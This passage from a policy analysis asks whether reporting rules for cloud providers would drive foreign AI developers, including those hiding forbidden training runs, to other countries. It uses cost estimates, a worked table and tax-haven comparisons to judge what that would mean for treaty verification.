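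Chinese companies are the clearest case of customers moving in response to American rules. Once they could no longer buy chips, they rented them in neighbouring countries. According to Lebanon24, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected about 64 percent of Chinese AI computing held abroad (505.8 of 794.2 megawatts) to be in South-east Asia by the end of 2026. Being refused chips is a much stronger reason to move than a reporting requirement, but the Chinese case shows that large AI customers will cross borders to get computing power.

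Chinese developers can still rent computing power in the United States, but it is uncertain whether they will. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* warns that the world could split into American and Chinese technology systems. If that happened, American records would cover much less of what Chinese developers do, so a treaty body would need reports from Chinese providers.

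### Who can leave cheaply?

The cost of leaving depends on what the customer runs. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, estimated that the EU's proposed sovereignty rules would cost €115 billion over ten years, including about €79 billion to redesign and rewrite software built for global cloud platforms, ITPro reports. The European Commission's highest estimate was €18 billion. CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for the study and benefits if leaving looks expensive. American industry groups had the opposite interest when they told the Commerce Department that customers would leave.

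A developer training a model has much less to rewrite. Suppose it has 10 trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, and its provider charges 5 cents for every gigabyte that leaves:

10 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 40,000 gigabytes

40,000 gigabytes × $0.05 = $2,000

If the model has 500 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the finished weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and cost $50 to move. A copy from which training could resume would be several times larger, but the cost of moving it would still be trivial next to a $43 million order. Moving collections of video would cost more. The developer's staff would also have to adapt their training software to the new machines, which could take weeks.

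A foreign customer that wanted to switch providers would find it hard to get 10,000 linked, advanced chips that nobody else is using. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 percent of the world cloud market, according to TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends*, so there are fewer alternatives than the number of cloud companies suggests. A German developer might find enough chips at a European provider, but one that needed 60,000 would have far less choice.

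Customers of a model API can leave even more easily if another model does the job well enough. They may only need to change the address their software sends requests to and test the new model's answers. They can also switch to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, but a company that runs one on rented chips still appears in a cloud provider's records.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap may have changed since then, and it may vary widely between tasks. A company that sorts invoices would hardly notice a three-month lag, while one that sells a coding assistant might lose customers over it. A distiller wants the strongest model available, so it has more reason to keep using closed models and disguise its identity.

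### Which records would disappear?

When foreign customers leave a provider, its reports no longer cover what they do next. Customers with something to hide have the most reason to leave, so the number who remain is a poor guide to how much verifiers can still learn from the reports.

Suppose 1,000 foreign customers are above the reporting threshold, and 20 of them are hiding a forbidden training run. Suppose also that reporting causes 5 percent of the honest customers and half of the 20 to leave.

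| | Honest customers | Customers hiding a run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Leave | 49 | 10 | 59 |
| Remain | 931 | 10 | 941 |

Providers would keep 94 percent of these customers and could reasonably conclude that the rule had done little commercial harm, even though the treaty body would have lost half the cases it was looking for.

The absence of a report would then also be weaker evidence that a state is complying. In the earlier example, reports exposed half of all forbidden runs, and receiving no report lowered the treaty body's suspicion of a state from 10 percent to about 5 percent. If half of those runs moved to providers that do not report, reports would expose only a quarter of all forbidden runs, and receiving none would lower the suspicion only to about 8 percent.

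A developer could make the reports incomplete without closing its account. It could keep its website, its customer database and 19 ordinary training runs with an American provider and take only the twentieth run elsewhere. Market share would barely change, so the growth of US providers after 2013 is good evidence against a commercial disaster but much weaker evidence that the reports would stay complete.

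According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications noted in 2023 that hackers could similarly move to uncooperative providers outside the United States. The committee thought identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse and might cause friction with allies. A large training run is harder to relocate than a hacker's server, because few uncooperative providers have thousands of advanced chips. The risk of relocation will grow if more of them acquire such chips.

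### Would common rules keep customers in?

If every major provider had to file the same report, an honest customer would gain nothing by switching providers. ITIF opposes the American rule but wants the United States and like-minded countries to give companies clear legal frameworks for sharing information about cyber threats. A common reporting duty would go further, but it could remove most of the competitive disadvantage that the industry fears.

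It would do less to stop a cheat, who needs only one provider outside the system. The closest evidence comes from tax havens, many of which signed treaties after 2009 to exchange information about bank accounts. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) found that tax evaders mostly responded by moving deposits to havens without such a treaty, rather than bringing the money home.

Large-scale computing is harder to move offshore than money. A small island can host billions of dollars in deposits, but it would struggle to host 32,500 H100s, roughly the number needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A treaty therefore mainly needs to cover the countries with enough chips and electricity for a large run. It could leave out many small states without losing much coverage, but omitting China or a Gulf state with large data centres would create a serious gap.

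### Would customers trust a neutral body more?

Foreign customers might trust a treaty body more than the American government, particularly if the body could receive reports but not interrupt a service. That would remove one reason for distrust, since European politicians fear a switch-off by the American government, which can do both. But the body's members might include governments that a customer trusts even less than the American one.

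In June 2025 Singapore cooperated with a US inspection at Megaspeed, a data centre company, a few months after Singapore's police and customs had opened their own investigation. This suggests that states will accept outside checks when their own officials remain involved. However, it is only evidence of how a government responded, and Megaspeed's customers may have felt differently.

Treaty drafters could also add protections for customers. None has been tested on cloud customers facing a reporting duty, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

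Under **reciprocity**, American companies would be reported on the same terms as foreign ones. The Brazilian complaint about the exemption for American-owned clouds shows that unequal rules cause resentment, but not that equal rules would change where anyone rents computers.

**Limits on use and a right of appeal** were partly tested when the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield in July 2020. This 2016 arrangement between the EU and the United States gave Europeans assurances about American access to their data and an ombudsperson to handle complaints, but the court considered the protection inadequate. If many customers had chosen American clouds because of those safeguards, European providers should have gained market share after the ruling. Their share was below 16 percent in mid-2021, according to The Tech Capital, and 15 percent in 2022, according to Synergy. This evidence is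 weaker because companies could still transfer data under standard contracts. Even so, it suggests that such safeguards may not retain many customers, so they should be justified by the protection they give people.

Providers can easily tell customers about routine reports. If a provider reports every order above 10²⁵ operations, it can say so in the contract, and an honest developer can decide in advance whether it objects. The provider would have to preserve its records before telling a customer about a particular inquiry. The customer could then see the report and correct any mistakes.
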